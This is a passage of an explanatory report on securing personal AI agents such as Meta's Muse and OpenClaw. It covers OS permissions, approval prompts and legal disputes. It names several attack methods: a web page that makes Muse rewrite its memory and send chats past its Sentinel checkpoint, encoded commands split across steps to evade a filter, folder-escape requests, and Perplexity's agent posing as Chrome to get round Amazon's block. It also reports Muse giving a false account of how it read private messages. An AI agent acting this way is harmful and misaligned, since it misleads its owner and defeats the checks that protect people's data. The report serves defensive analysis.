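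An anonymous Meta employee told Koebler that the company had rushed out "half-baked protections" and that many senior engineers expected a massive data breach. A spokesperson said Meta was proud of its safety work. The prediction comes from one person's account, but internal documents also describe the flaws and the rush. Meta had fixed these flaws by the launch, and it offers its highest reward, $300,000, for reports of new flaws of this kind.

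A flaw like this has wider consequences in a provider's cloud than on a home computer. An OpenClaw agent that escapes from a virtual machine on someone's Mac mini can damage that computer, while a Muse agent that escapes may reach other people's machines. But Meta has specialists who can repair every machine at once, while many OpenClaw owners have to install a fix themselves.

In November, researchers got at data without a malicious skill, using a chain of flaws that let a single web page expose a Muse owner's private chats (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats*). Antipov (2026), in *ИИ больше нельзя верить*, adds that the page made Muse rewrite its own memory and that Sentinel let the chats go to an outside server. Sentinel is supposed to stop this kind of transfer, so the attack is strong evidence that a checkpoint outside the model can miss one too,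 although it doesn't show how often Sentinel succeeds.

### The promised confidential version

Meta has promised a Confidential VM and aimed to release it before the end of 2026. Meta says it will encrypt the whole machine, including conversations with Muse, using a key that only the owner holds. The VM will run in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that prevents even the computer's operator from reading the VM's memory.

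Such systems are hard to build correctly. WhatsApp uses this technology for AI features such as message summaries, which require a model to read the messages. The security company Trail of Bits audited that system and found flaws, which Meta has since patched. Trail of Bits advises developers in *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) never to trust data that the protected environment hasn't measured, meaning checked against a known fingerprint.

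If it works, the confidential version will protect owners from Meta's staff and from someone who breaks into Meta's systems. It won't make the agent harder to hijack, because the agent will still have to read decoded email from strangers.

### A measured filter for OpenClaw

In *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand*, Shan, Xin and colleagues (2026) measured how much a filter between the model and the computer improves OpenClaw's security. They ran 47 malicious scenarios on each of six models, with and without the filter, allowing up to three turns per scenario. The scenarios included encoded commands, hidden instructions in documents, attempts to leave a folder and requests for administrator rights.

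The filter has four parts:

- A list of known-safe commands lets routine operations through quickly, unless they involve sensitive files.
- A check of the command's apparent purpose looks for disguises, such as an encoded command that the computer decodes and runs.
- A set of 35 patterns catches known signs of attack, such as uploading files or reading login keys.
- A guard blocks high-risk tools outside the sandbox.

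The filter combines the results into a risk level. In the tests, it required a person's approval for medium-risk and high-risk actions and blocked critical-risk ones by default. If nobody answers in time, it blocks the action.

| Model | Attacks blocked without the filter | Extra attacks the filter blocked | Attacks blocked with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.0% | 4 | 91.5% |
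| Qwen3 Max | 68.1% | 2 | 72.3% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 48.9% | 8 | 65.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27.7% | 2 | 31.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.4% | 1 | 25.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 17.0% | 1 | 19.1% |

Across the six models, 156 of 282 attacks succeeded without the filter, and the filter stopped 18 of those, about 12%. The choice of model mattered much more, as DeepSeek with the filter still blocked less than a quarter as many attacks as Claude did without it. All six models date from early 2026 or before, so the ranking is outdated.

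The filter missed attacks partly because it checked each tool call separately. An attacker could write an encoded file in one step, decode it in the next and run it in a third, and no single step would match the filter's patterns. DeepSeek ran all three encoded attacks even with the filter on.

Shan and colleagues' most alarming figure is the average defence rate against sandbox escape, which was only 17%. It comes from just three scenarios: a path that led up and out of the agent's folder, a direct request for a system file, and a link created inside the folder to a file outside it. With six models that makes 18 attempts, of which the defences stopped about three.

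The "sandbox" in these tests was only a folder the agent was supposed to stay in, so the 17% doesn't measure how well containers or virtual machines work. The models received a plausible request for a file and had no particular reason to refuse it. In a container that holds none of the owner's files, an agent following the same request would find only the container's own system files. Shan and colleagues recommend containers or virtual machines for this reason.

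The filter adds less than 50 milliseconds to each tool call, which is little next to the 2 to 5 seconds the model typically takes per turn. Approving actions may take the owner much longer. The researchers did not test the filter with real people approving actions or measure how it affects the agent's usefulness, leaving both for later work. Someone who gets a request at 3 a.m. will probably not answer, and the agent will then have to leave a legitimate job unfinished.

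### Treating the agent like an untrusted user

Pirch and colleagues begin by comparing an AI agent to an operating system, since operating systems have kept untrusted users and programs apart for decades. They treat the model as the user and the harness as the kernel, which should check every action. Tools correspond to the requests programs make to the kernel, and skills to the programs themselves.

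In tests against attackers with modest abilities, several protections in OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw failed. All four agents, including the security-focused IronClaw, mixed trusted and untrusted text in one context, as if an operating system let every program write to the same memory. All four also enforced their file-access rules at the same privilege level as the code that handled incoming text, so an attacker who took over that code could interfere with the rules as well.

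Many of the failures have known fixes. For example, a harness can run its file checks in a separate process with its own permissions, much as Muse runs Sentinel outside the cell. Mixed text is harder to fix, and Pirch and colleagues conclude that some abilities of these agents remain insecure by design. They also found that running the agents securely takes detailed knowledge and careful configuration, which is a burden for someone who installed one to reduce their administrative work.

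### Microsoft's advice for people who host their own agent

Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026) recommends treating OpenClaw as "untrusted code execution with persistent credentials" and keeping it off ordinary personal and work computers. It advises anyone who still wants to try OpenClaw to use a device or virtual machine that isn't used for daily work, set up dedicated accounts for the agent, and give it no sensitive data.

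Microsoft also advises owners to limit which outside addresses the machine can contact, prefer short-lived tokens, check the agent's saved instructions for unexpected rules, and keep logs and backups. It recommends reinstalling regularly, and immediately if the agent behaves strangely. In its example, a malicious skill steals tokens and then uses them through normal connections. Because the tokens are valid, this activity can look like the agent's ordinary work, so Microsoft recommends planning for a rebuild instead of relying on prevention alone.

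Many of the detailed recommendations involve Microsoft's own security products, and the advice dates from February, before OpenClaw 2.0. The basic precautions don't depend on those products or on the OpenClaw version, but they rule out most of the reasons people install an agent, because an owner's real inbox is full of sensitive data. Microsoft accepts this and says that for most environments it may be right not to use OpenClaw at all.

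### One task, three set-ups

Suppose a client emails to move Thursday's meeting to another city. The agent should buy a train ticket for about 90 dollars, add the trip to the calendar and reply to the client.

In the main-computer setup, OpenClaw runs under the owner's everyday account and uses the owner's browser. In the separate setup, it runs on a Mac mini with its own email address and a prepaid card holding $150, and the owner forwards the client's message to it. In the cloud setup, the agent runs on a provider's virtual machine connected to the owner's real mailbox and calendar. It pays with a one-time card and asks before it buys or sends anything, as Muse should.

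| | Main computer | Separate machine, own accounts | Cloud machine, connected accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a hijacked agent could read | The whole mailbox, most personal files and every logged-in website | Forwarded messages, its own notes and any calendar the owner shares | The whole mailbox and calendar, and anything copied to the machine |
| What it could change | Files, mail and settings in logged-in accounts | Its own machine, and the shared calendar if it has editing rights | Mail and calendar, as far as the connections and approvals allow |
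| Money it could spend | Whatever saved cards and open bank sessions allow | Up to 150 dollars | Purchases the owner approves by mistake, or any the checkpoint misses |
| What the owner gives up | Almost no convenience | Automatic handling of new mail and replies from the owner's own address | Work with local files and programs, and some privacy from the provider |

The separate Mac mini limits the damage most, but mainly because of which accounts are signed in on it. If the owner signs in to their real mailbox there, a hijacked agent can read and send nearly as much mail as it could on the main computer, and the separate machine protects only local files. An agent on the main computer with its own email address can't log in to the owner's mailbox directly, but it may still reach the owner's mail through the open browser.

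Using separate accounts is a recurring inconvenience. Forwarding an email to the agent takes seconds, but the owner first has to notice it, which is part of what the agent was supposed to do. The client also gets a reply from an unfamiliar address and might reasonably wonder whether it is genuine.

The cloud set-up keeps most of the convenience and protects the laptop. The agent still has all three parts of the lethal trifecta, so if it were hijacked, it could leak mail if the outgoing checks fail. Making the mailbox read-only would stop the agent from deleting or sending messages, so the owner would have to send the reply. Restricting the web to one railway company's site would block many ways to leak mail, but the agent could no longer compare fares elsewhere.

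Another option is to split the job between two agents. One reads the mailbox without web access and passes on only the date, time and city. The other, with a browser and a one-time card but no mailbox, buys the ticket. A malicious email could still result in a ticket to the wrong city, but the second agent would have no private mail to leak. Software outside both agents would have to check that only those three details pass between them, and the owner would need a different set of details for almost every new kind of task.

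## Can ordinary users judge what they are approving?

Many of the limits that protect an agent's owner work only if the owner makes good decisions about what the agent may do. The owner makes some of these decisions at setup, such as whether the agent may read their mailbox from then on. They make others through approval prompts, where they confirm a single action, such as sending a particular email, before the agent takes it.

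The permissions an owner grants at setup cover actions that nobody can list yet, and they stay in force until the owner changes them. An approval prompt concerns a specific action, but it may arrive while the owner is in a meeting, and the owner can judge only what it shows. The agent may also skip the prompt for anything the owner authorised at setup.

### What an owner has to know at setup

Before granting a standing permission, an owner needs to know what it covers, which its name may not make clear. For example, permission to read notifications let Muse read Signal messages. The owner also needs to consider who can send messages to a connected mailbox and how permissions combine. An agent with both email and a browser, for instance, can get into a gym account that nobody connected. The owner can't yet know some relevant facts, such as which skills the agent will have in six months.

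Experience with phones may give people the wrong idea of what they can safely approve on a Mac. An iPhone keeps an app like Muse out of email and iMessage whatever its owner agrees to, but a Mac lets the app in if the owner agrees. Gruber (2026), in *Apple Is Going to Further Tighten the Screws on Full Disk Access*, thinks many non-technical Mac owners click OK to every request because they assume Apple wouldn't let them allow anything truly dangerous. He knows the Mac well, but this is a guess. He has no count of people who got into trouble this way, and asked Apple shop employees whether they were seeing more complaints.

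Full Disk Access is unusually hard to judge. When an app wants a person's contacts, macOS shows a standard prompt that includes the app's reason for asking. Tsai (2026), in *Unspecified Full Disk Access Screw Tightening*, points out that Full Disk Access has no such prompt. Each app writes its own instructions for granting it in System Settings, so people learn what the permission means mainly from the company that wants it. Tsai also finds Apple's own wording unclear.

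Full Disk Access on macOS is all or nothing. Tsai makes a spam filter that needs to read mail, but the only permission that allows this also exposes messages and browsing history. Respectable programs ask for Full Disk Access for reasons like this, so a request from an agent looks normal. Tsai's apps depend on the permission, so he has an interest in how Apple restricts it, though he would rather ask for less. The Eclectic Light Company, a website about Macs, also reports that people misunderstand how macOS protects folders and grant Full Disk Access unnecessarily.

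A single feature can require several broad permissions. Fortune (2026) reports that ChatGPT's plug-in for Apple Messages needs Full Disk Access, Accessibility and AppleScript, which lets one app control another. OpenAI says that turning on the plug-in doesn't by itself make ChatGPT start reading conversations. The permissions would allow ChatGPT to read them, so the owner has to trust OpenAI on this.

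An agent may even gain access without asking for it. The Eclectic Light Company's *Why all this privacy protection?* (2025) explains that when someone runs a command tool, macOS checks the permissions of the program that started it. That program is often Terminal, the app where people type commands, and many users give Terminal Full Disk Access for convenience. Moren (2026), in *Apple is changing Full Disk Access in macOS*, lists Terminal among the three apps with that permission on his laptop. Someone who granted Terminal that permission years ago and now starts an agent from it may be giving the agent access to nearly the whole disk.

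### The dispute over Muse and Apple Messages

In September 2026, Jason Aten, a columnist for the business magazine Inc., wrote that Muse had read his private messages. He had been discussing the new iPhones with his podcast co-host. Moments later, according to passages quoted in TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer’s private messages without permission*, Muse suggested turning the conversation into a column and offered to do the research. It also pointed out a message from his editor about having a column ready for Monday. Aten wrote that he had never given Muse permission to read his messages and remembered explicitly choosing not to.

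Meta disputed this. Andy Stone, its vice-president of communications, said Muse can read Apple's Messages only when both Full Disk Access in macOS and the Messages connector in Muse are on. *Apple Says It Will Further Lock Down MacOS* (Heer, 2026) compares this with Aten's later reply that he had "explicitly declined to connect Messages" but found the connector enabled when he checked afterwards. Aten also seems to say that he turned Full Disk Access on and then off, and that Muse could still read his messages. Heer finds the order of events confusing and isn't sure Aten meant this.

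Reece, a software developer, then tested what macOS allows. In *Muse privacy and trust* (2026), he describes adding code to his own Mac app, which runs outside Apple's sandbox, as Muse does. The code tried to open the Messages database, but macOS blocked it because the app didn't have Full Disk Access. Reece next tried to read the database by having his app control another program, such as Terminal, that might have that access. This time macOS displayed a window asking whether to allow it, which Reece thinks Aten would have noticed.

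Jeff Johnson, whom both Heer and Tsai quote, recorded what a new user of Muse sees on a Mac. The app could open the right page of System Settings, but only the user could grant Full Disk Access. Johnson concluded that if Muse uploaded the Messages database, as Aten claims, Aten must have granted the permission. Tsai comes to a similar but gentler view, that Muse seems to have asked and Aten either forgot agreeing or didn't understand what he was doing.

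Reece's and Johnson's tests make it very unlikely that Muse opened the database if Full Disk Access had never been on. They don't explain why the connector was on. Aten may have enabled it by mistake, or Muse's setup may have enabled it despite his answer. Reece tested macOS with his own app, so his result can't show how Meta's settings behaved.

It is also unclear what happened if Aten turned Full Disk Access off again. Heer writes that if Muse still had access after that, macOS may have a security problem. A simpler possibility is that Muse uploaded the database while the permission was on and kept reading that copy. That would explain how it could access old messages, but not any that arrived later.

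Reece tested access to the database, but Muse might also be able to read messages from an open Messages window, using the accessibility and screenshot tools that let it read Signal messages on a Mac. Whether something like this happened to Aten is only a guess, and it doesn't fit well with his claim that Muse uploaded the database.

### What owners can find out afterwards

When Aten asked Muse how it knew, it first said that it had read his notifications, an explanation Reece says it clearly hallucinated. TechRadar calls the answer a lie, which would require Muse to have known it was false. A model asked how it knew something produces a plausible answer from the text in its context, and that text may not record which permission supplied the information. For the same reason, an agent may be wrong when it tells its owner that it can't read their messages.

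People's memories aren't much more reliable. Paul reports that the Meta employee whom Muse reminded to answer her sister on Signal wrote that she didn't "recall being asked about this", even though she worked for the company that makes the agent. Moren writes about Apple products and now questions most permission requests. When he checked his two Macs, he found that three apps had Full Disk Access on the desktop but weren't on the laptop's list. One app on the laptop's list was missing from the desktop's "for whatever reason".

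Checking the settings may not help either. The Eclectic Light Company's *Why you can’t trust Privacy & Security* describes how macOS can list an app as blocked from a folder such as Documents when the app still has access. This can happen after the owner has used the app's Open or Save window to reach the folder. To end the access reliably, the owner has to type a reset command in Terminal and restart the Mac. The flaw concerns ordinary folders, so it doesn't explain how Muse read Aten's messages.

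Even a correct list of permissions doesn't show how an app used them. An app might ask for Full Disk Access to read mail and then alter the owner's backups. Tsai says the owner would have no way to see this. The agent's own log could help, and Meta promises a complete record of what Muse does, but an owner in a dispute with Meta would have to rely on Meta's record.

Screenshots of the settings, taken on the day of setup, would be more reliable than memory. In Aten's case, they might have shown whether the connector was off when he finished. Someone who has already lost track of the settings can disconnect everything and reconnect each service when the agent next needs it. Fast Company Middle East reports that Muse's owners can change or withdraw access at any time and tell the agent to forget specific things it has learned.

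### Approving one action at a time

An approval prompt avoids some of these problems because the owner sees the details before deciding. For an email, those details are the recipient, the full text and any attachments. A payment is harder to judge. The owner can't tell from "Pay the landlord 84 dollars?" whether the water bill is genuine or forged, unless the prompt also shows the account number and the owner checks it.

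If the model writes the approval prompt, an instruction hidden in an email could distort its description of the action. For a payment, the harness can avoid this by showing the recipient and amount directly from the request it is about to carry out. This works less well for shell commands, because most people can't read them.

Adding approval prompts may not make users safer, because people who see too many tend to stop reading them. This is called approval fatigue. Meta's executives told Axios that asking people to approve every small action can lead them to approve requests reflexively. Ben Lovejoy, a technology writer quoted by Tsai, complains that Apple's macOS Sequoia made people reconfirm permission for screen recording every week and after every restart. Someone who needs screen recording for work will give the same answer each time, so they have little reason to keep reading the question.

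These are observations rather than measurements, and not everyone reacts this way. Moren, who says he is hardly the average user, says he became stricter as Apple added more detailed controls. He now refuses a request unless he clearly understands the reason for it, and sometimes has to go back and turn on a permission that an app needed.

A high acceptance rate doesn't prove that people have stopped paying attention. If an agent's requests are right 999 times out of 1,000, a perfectly careful owner will approve 99.9% of them, while an owner who never reads them will approve 100%. To tell the two apart, a developer would have to plant bad requests in a test and count how many people refuse them.

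Developers can also let software make some of the decisions, as Anthropic does with Claude Code's auto mode. Fatigue doesn't affect an automated check, but an attacker can repeatedly use a method that gets around it, such as the one Johann Rehberger found for auto mode.

### Which actions Muse asks about

Muse combines Sentinel's automated checks with fewer prompts. According to Axios, it requires approval for more sensitive actions and lets lower-risk tasks go ahead if the owner has already authorised them. Meta says the actions that need approval include sending an email and buying something.

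Meta's stated reason for using fewer prompts is the safety concern that users will approve requests reflexively. The company also has a commercial reason, since a personal agent that keeps asking questions saves its owner little work.

When an agent can carry out authorised tasks without asking again, the owner's earlier decisions matter more. Someone planning a holiday could, for example, use Muse's narrower permissions to let the agent book with one hotel chain for one week. That takes some thought, and a person in a hurry may choose a broader permission to get fewer questions later. The choice can be expensive because, as Paul notes, Meta's terms hold users responsible for what the agent does.

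The arrangement also depends on correctly identifying which actions are sensitive. A purchase is easy to recognise as sensitive, but reading a notification seems routine, and that is how Muse read Signal messages on Android. Asking the user to approve each outgoing email wouldn't have prevented this, because the agent had already read the private text.

Muse may also have failed to ask before making a plainly sensitive purchase, the Airbnb booking that Constantin reports. If the booking was real, Muse may have skipped the prompt or treated the purchase as already authorised, or the employee may have approved the booking without taking it in. Each explanation would call for a different fix, and the employee's post doesn't show which is right.

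### A thousand actions a month

Fewer prompts could be safer. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a month, 20 of which are irreversible, and each action has a 0.1% chance of being wrong. On average, it makes one error a month and one irreversible error every 50 months.

Suppose the owner stops reading carefully and catches 10% of the errors when the agent asks about everything, but reads properly and catches 80% when it asks only about the 20 irreversible actions. With an error rate of 0.001 per action, the expected number of irreversible errors that get through is 20 × 0.001 × (1 − the share caught), which is 0.018 in the first case and 0.004 in the second.

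| | Prompts for all 1,000 actions | Prompts for the 20 irreversible actions |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed share of errors caught | 10% | 80% among the 20, none elsewhere |
| Irreversible errors that get through each month | 0.018 | 0.004 |
| Average time between them | About 4.6 years | About 21 years |
| Reversible errors that get through each month | 0.882 | 0.980 |

Asking less often cuts irreversible errors by more than three quarters, but it adds roughly one reversible error per owner each year. Even a rate that may seem low to one owner produces many errors across a provider's customers. Among 2.5 million owners, about the number who were using Muse daily in October, there would be 45,000 irreversible errors a month with prompts for everything and 10,000 with prompts for the 20.

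Reviewing 20 prompts a month would also take less time than reviewing 1,000, even if the owner spent longer on each one. At five seconds each, 1,000 prompts take about 83 minutes. The owner could spend half a minute on each of 20 prompts and finish in ten minutes.

The result depends on the assumed catch rates. An unusually patient owner who caught 80% of errors across all 1,000 prompts would let through the same 0.004 irreversible errors and catch most of the reversible ones too, so more prompts would be safer for that person. If someone caught only 10% of errors even with 20 prompts, the irreversible errors would stay at 0.018, and the shorter list would only save time.

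The harness also has to recognise which actions are irreversible, though in this example it can make many mistakes. It could fail to ask about 17 of the 20 and still let through slightly fewer irreversible errors than prompting for everything would, mainly because an owner prompted for everything catches only 10% of errors. If the owner caught half the errors across all 1,000 prompts, the harness could miss only seven.

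This assumes that errors are accidents and equally likely in every action. An attacker would target irreversible actions and try to make each request look right, for example by forging a water bill. The owner might then catch far fewer than 80% of the bad requests. A prepaid card holding 150 dollars would limit the loss even if the owner approved the payment.

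## What can operating systems and websites refuse to an agent?

Platforms, meaning the operating systems and online services an agent works through, can refuse it access to files, apps and accounts even if its owner has approved that access. Similarly, a card company refuses any payment above a prepaid card's balance.

### Why the operating system is a strong place for a rule

When a program on a Mac tries to open the Messages archive, macOS checks whether the owner has allowed that program to read it, then opens the file or returns an error. The model isn't involved in this check, so if the owner hasn't allowed access, the file stays closed even when an injected instruction gets the model to try to open it.

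macOS applies the same check no matter who wrote the program. Anyone can copy OpenClaw's code and remove its limits, but the modified copy still needs macOS's permission to access the file.

However, the operating system controls only what passes through it. A cloud agent connected to a Gmail account gets the mail from Google, so no setting on the owner's Mac affects that. macOS also cannot detect whether a program with access to the mail is sorting it or stealing it. A hijacked agent can also try to persuade the owner to grant it access, for instance by claiming that it needs one more permission to finish a job.

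### Apple's restrictions of 2026

Apple's first changes came with macOS 27 (Golden Gate). macOS keeps each user's privacy choices in a database, and Apple moved that database out of reach of apps with Full Disk Access, according to a post quoted in Tsai's *Golden Gate Application Support Protection*. Previously, an attacker with that permission alone could have changed the owner's privacy settings.

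macOS 27 also protects the data folders of some apps that run outside Apple's sandbox. Another post Tsai quotes describes how Terminal could no longer open the Firefox browser's folder but could still open that of MacPass, a password manager. The difference came from a list of selected apps built into macOS. Browser folders usually hold the cookies that keep people logged in, so this protection matters if an agent can run shell commands.

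Apps can store data in separate areas called containers. Crosley explains in *macOS 27 Denies Cross-Team Container Access Without Asking* that macOS 27 blocks an app from opening another developer's containers and doesn't ask the owner for permission, so a tired owner has no prompt to approve by mistake. But developers may take a while to find the cause of a failure, because macOS still gives the app the path to a folder it can't open.

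On 2 October 2026, Apple announced that it would tighten Full Disk Access. Its notice, reproduced by Gruber, said that some developers were using the permission in ways that exposed people's data without their full understanding. Granting it would require "very explicit user action". Apple expected the risk to grow as AI agents became more capable, and noted that access to a communication app can compromise the privacy of the people its user writes to. Apple named no company, but Heer thinks it was clearly responding to Jason Aten's claim about Muse. Pogorelec (2026) noted in *Apple tightens macOS disk access as AI agents become more powerful* that Apple gave no release date or details of the controls.

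The details came on 16 November, in the second test version of macOS 27.3. Until then, a single setting called Device Control and Data Access had let an app send email, monitor the keyboard, record the screen and control any other app, according to Hackett (2026), in *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls*. Apple divided this setting in two and changed Full Disk Access as well:

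- Accessibility is now for assistive technology, such as software that reads the screen aloud. Developers of these tools can ask Apple for an entitlement, a special right for their app, that keeps the older and simpler setup.
- System & App Protection Override is for other apps that control programs or automate tasks. The owner can choose which apps the agent may control, for example Mail but not Messages. An owner who bypasses the protections instead lets the agent control the whole Mac, see every window and record every keystroke. Viticci (2026), in *macOS 27.3’s Full Disk Access Changes Are Better Than I Feared*, quotes this description from Apple's support page.
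- Full Disk Access still exists, but the owner can now give an app selected protected folders instead.

Tsai (2026), in *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3*, describes what an owner has to do to grant the full permission:

1. Open System Settings, click the plus button and find the app on the disk. Apps that needed the permission used to appear in the list by themselves, and users could also drag them there.
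2. Pass over the default button, Choose Folders, and click Bypass System Protections.
3. Click a separate red OK button for each type of data the app could access.
4. Click Turn On Full Disk Access, enter a password and confirm the change.

The password should stop an agent that can already click buttons from granting itself the permission, unless the agent has the password.

Apple also added reminders. System Settings shows a red stop sign beside any app with Full Disk Access, and the menu bar lists such apps. Another indicator appears when one app controls another. According to *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026), owners can make an app ask every time it needs access. That suits an agent that works while its owner is at the computer, but one that runs overnight would have to wait until morning for approval.

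The third test version, released in early December, introduced Private Folders. *Latest macOS 27.3 beta adds a privacy middle ground for AI apps* (Pandey, 2026) describes the feature as a way for apps to request particular sensitive folders. Before an owner gives an app access to the Mail or Messages folder, macOS shows how many emails or messages the folder contains and how old the earliest ones are. According to *Sabe quantos emails e mensagens expõe ao dar acesso a uma app* (Neto, 2026), macOS also warns owners that the app will be able to read, delete, change and export everything there, including future messages.

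Suppose the tenant with the water bill keeps years of mail on a Mac. The tenant could now give the agent access to the Mail folder without also exposing text messages and browsing history. The warning might show that the folder holds 40,000 emails going back to 2012, which is more informative than the name "Full Disk Access". The agent needs only the landlord's message, but it could still read and delete all 40,000 emails.

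Tsai wants a read-only option for this reason. He worries less about apps reading his data because he blocks most of them from the internet, but an agent whose model runs on a provider's server can't work under such a block. He also points out that apps still can't tell macOS which folders they need or find out which ones the owner has chosen. Owners therefore depend on each app's instructions.

The new controls also leave existing permissions in force. If someone gave Muse Full Disk Access in September, Muse keeps it until they change the setting. The controls were still in testing in early December, so Apple could alter them before release.

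### iPhones, Android phones and Windows computers

Unlike Mac owners, iPhone owners can't waive most of these protections. Moren compares Full Disk Access on a Mac to a power of attorney, which lets an agent act for someone who may not fully know what was done until afterwards.

| System | Data stored by other apps | Other apps' notifications | Controlling other apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone | Closed, except what an app shares | Closed | Closed, except for actions an app offers |
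| Android | Private app data mostly closed | Open with notification access | Open with accessibility access |
| Mac | Much of it open with Full Disk Access or, in the 27.3 tests, by folder | Readable when visible, with screen recording | Open with the owner's permission |
| Windows | Mostly open to ordinary desktop programs | Open with the owner's permission | Mostly open, except programs with higher rights |

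Android keeps each app's private files separate, much as the iPhone does, but it allows broad exceptions. One is notification access, which let Muse read Signal messages in the Reuters tests. The owner turns this access on in a special part of the settings, and recent versions of Android also let the owner exclude particular apps, so an agent can pass on delivery alerts without seeing Signal notifications. Since Android 13, an app installed from outside an app store usually can't get notification or accessibility access until the owner lifts an extra restriction.

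Windows has traditionally given a desktop program most of the rights of the person who starts it, so OpenClaw can read that person's documents without triggering a prompt. In late 2025 Microsoft began testing a stricter arrangement, called experimental agentic features, which gives an agent its own user account and a separate workspace and requires it to request access to personal folders such as Documents and Downloads. The arrangement is off by default, and only an administrator can turn it on, for everyone who uses the computer.

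This arrangement resembles the separate user account that a careful owner might set up by hand. Microsoft's switch is off by default, but it covers only agents built to use the new workspace. An owner can leave it off and still install OpenClaw as an ordinary program.

### Objections to Apple's restrictions

Many useful programs, such as backup software and screen readers, need the same permissions as agents. Apple's entitlements are meant to spare such programs the new warnings, and Apple says known apps will behave the same for now even without an entitlement. Dave Nanian, who makes the backup program SuperDuper, tried the test version, and his program seemed to work as before. But Tsai couldn't tell whether the backup entitlement only removes warnings or will become necessary for some functions. If it becomes necessary, Apple will decide which backup programs can work fully.

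Kevin Grant, a developer whom Tsai quotes, doubts that apps without an entitlement will handle every combination of permissions an owner might choose. With ten folders or apps to allow or refuse, there are 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, combinations. He would prefer the app to present the combination it needs in words the owner can understand. That would reduce mistakes but give the app's developer more influence over what owners grant.

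Companies have complained about losing control as well. Their IT departments could once give security software accessibility access on staff computers without asking the employee. In early test versions of macOS 27, Apple replaced this with a prompt that the employee could decline. Makers of security and monitoring tools objected in a thread on Apple's developer forum, *Supported mechanism to provision Accessibility for an MDM-managed security agent*, that employees could now stop software their employer required. An Apple engineer replied, "We really want the user to be in control here." Apple restored the employer's ability to grant the access in later test versions, but employees could usually switch it off. One developer found that the switch was locked for a command-line program, which looked like a bug.

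People who own their Macs worry that Apple will overrule them. Gruber (2024) wrote that he wants most of his apps in a sandbox but also wants to be able to give trusted ones wider access. In October he feared that Apple would take this choice away. After seeing the November version, he concluded that it gave users more control, because they can still grant Full Disk Access and can now also grant narrower access. The protection of Firefox's folder is harder to defend as giving users control, since a commenter on Tsai's blog complained of having no way to opt out when editing files that Firefox's users are supposed to be able to edit.

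A harder objection is that Apple sells a rival to the agents it restricts. Viticci writes that Siri has similarly broad access but doesn't go through the same permission screens or appear in the Full Disk Access list. Heer adds that users have to exclude apps from Siri and Apple's other AI features, whereas other companies' agents need permission first. He doesn't believe Apple's motive is to protect Siri, but he thinks Siri stayed poor for a decade partly because Apple never let it face competition. He would rather have lawmakers write the rules than platform owners.

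Viticci replies that the restrictions may help Apple's rivals, since people who distrust Meta or OpenAI can now try their agents while giving them access to only a few folders. This is plausible, but it doesn't answer the complaint about unequal treatment. Apple could answer it by listing Siri's access in the same settings, with the same warnings and option to limit it to chosen folders.

All of these arguments depend on the controls working. Tsai still gets support requests from customers whose Macs don't record permissions correctly. In the worst cases, they have to either reinstall the system or turn off one of macOS's central protections to repair the records.

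### How websites recognise agents

A website can't inspect a visitor's computer, so it has to rely on several clues in the requests it receives.

- Browsers and bots send a name with each request. An honest agent can use its own, but another can call itself Google Chrome.
- The internet address may belong to a data centre. This can expose a cloud agent such as Muse, but an agent on a home computer normally shares its owner's address.
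- An agent may click unusually fast, move the pointer in straight lines or leave traces of automation software.
- Some agents sign their requests cryptographically, and the website checks the signature against a public key. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent has done this since 2025.

Many sites also publish a robots.txt file, which lists what automated visitors should avoid but cannot block them. A signature is much more reliable, but it proves only which agent sent a request. An agent trying to pass as a person can leave the signature out.

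Agents that use their owner's browser are the hardest to recognise. The owner has already logged in, so the site receives the same cookie from the same browser and IP address as when the owner is shopping. An agent's request to buy a pair of shoes can therefore be identical to the owner's. The site can only look for unusual behaviour, but people who use screen readers or form-filling programs may also behave unusually.

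When few of a website's visitors are agents, many of the visitors it flags as agents can be people. Suppose a shop receives a million visits, 2% of them from agents, and its detector catches 95% of agents while wrongly flagging 1% of people. It catches 19,000 of the 20,000 agents but also flags 9,800 people, so about a third of the visitors it flags are human. If the shop blocks everyone it flags, it loses customers.

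### Shops and banks that refuse or admit agents

Some services rely mainly on their terms of use to restrict agents. Since February 2026, eBay's user agreement has barred AI agents from placing orders without human review unless eBay permits it. Such a rule gives the company grounds to close a customer's account even if its software can't detect every agent, and the customer may never have read the terms.

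Banks can require a separate confirmation, for example in an app on the customer's phone. This works even if the bank can't tell who is using the browser, as long as the agent can't operate the phone too. But customers lose the convenience of unattended payment. JPMorgan Chase goes further by refusing to let agents act in customers' accounts, even for tasks that a customer has knowingly handed over.

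Other companies have built separate channels for agents. OpenAI and Stripe published a protocol in September 2025 that lets a shop accept an order from ChatGPT without ChatGPT clicking through the shop's pages. Visa followed in October with a system for recognising approved shopping agents. The shop knows it is dealing with an agent and can limit what the agent may do. The agents' owners get a more dependable connection, but only to the shops that take part, and a small open-source project may find it harder than OpenAI to gain approval.

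### Amazon's case against Perplexity

In November 2025, Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI search company, in federal court in San Francisco over Comet, Perplexity's browser. Comet's built-in agent can log in to a customer's Amazon account and buy things. Amazon alleged that Comet identified itself as Google Chrome to hide the agent. Amazon also said that it introduced a technical block in August 2025, and that Perplexity released an update within a day that got around it.

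Perplexity argued that an agent working for a customer should have the same rights as that customer. On this view, asking software to buy something is no different from asking a friend. Perplexity also accused Amazon of protecting its advertising, which an agent can ignore. Amazon replied that other services that buy things for people identify themselves and respect a shop's decision about whether to serve them.

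The legal question is whether the customer's permission is enough when the website objects. A 2016 federal appeals court ruling, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, favours Amazon. The court held that Power Ventures had broken computer-fraud law by continuing to use Facebook accounts after Facebook told it to stop, even though the accounts' owners had agreed.

In March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney temporarily barred Perplexity from using the agent in its Comet browser in password-protected parts of Amazon. She found that Amazon was likely to win because Comet had the customers' permission but not Amazon's. The appeals court put her order on hold later that month, so Comet could continue. Neither decision was a final ruling on whether the customers' permission is enough.

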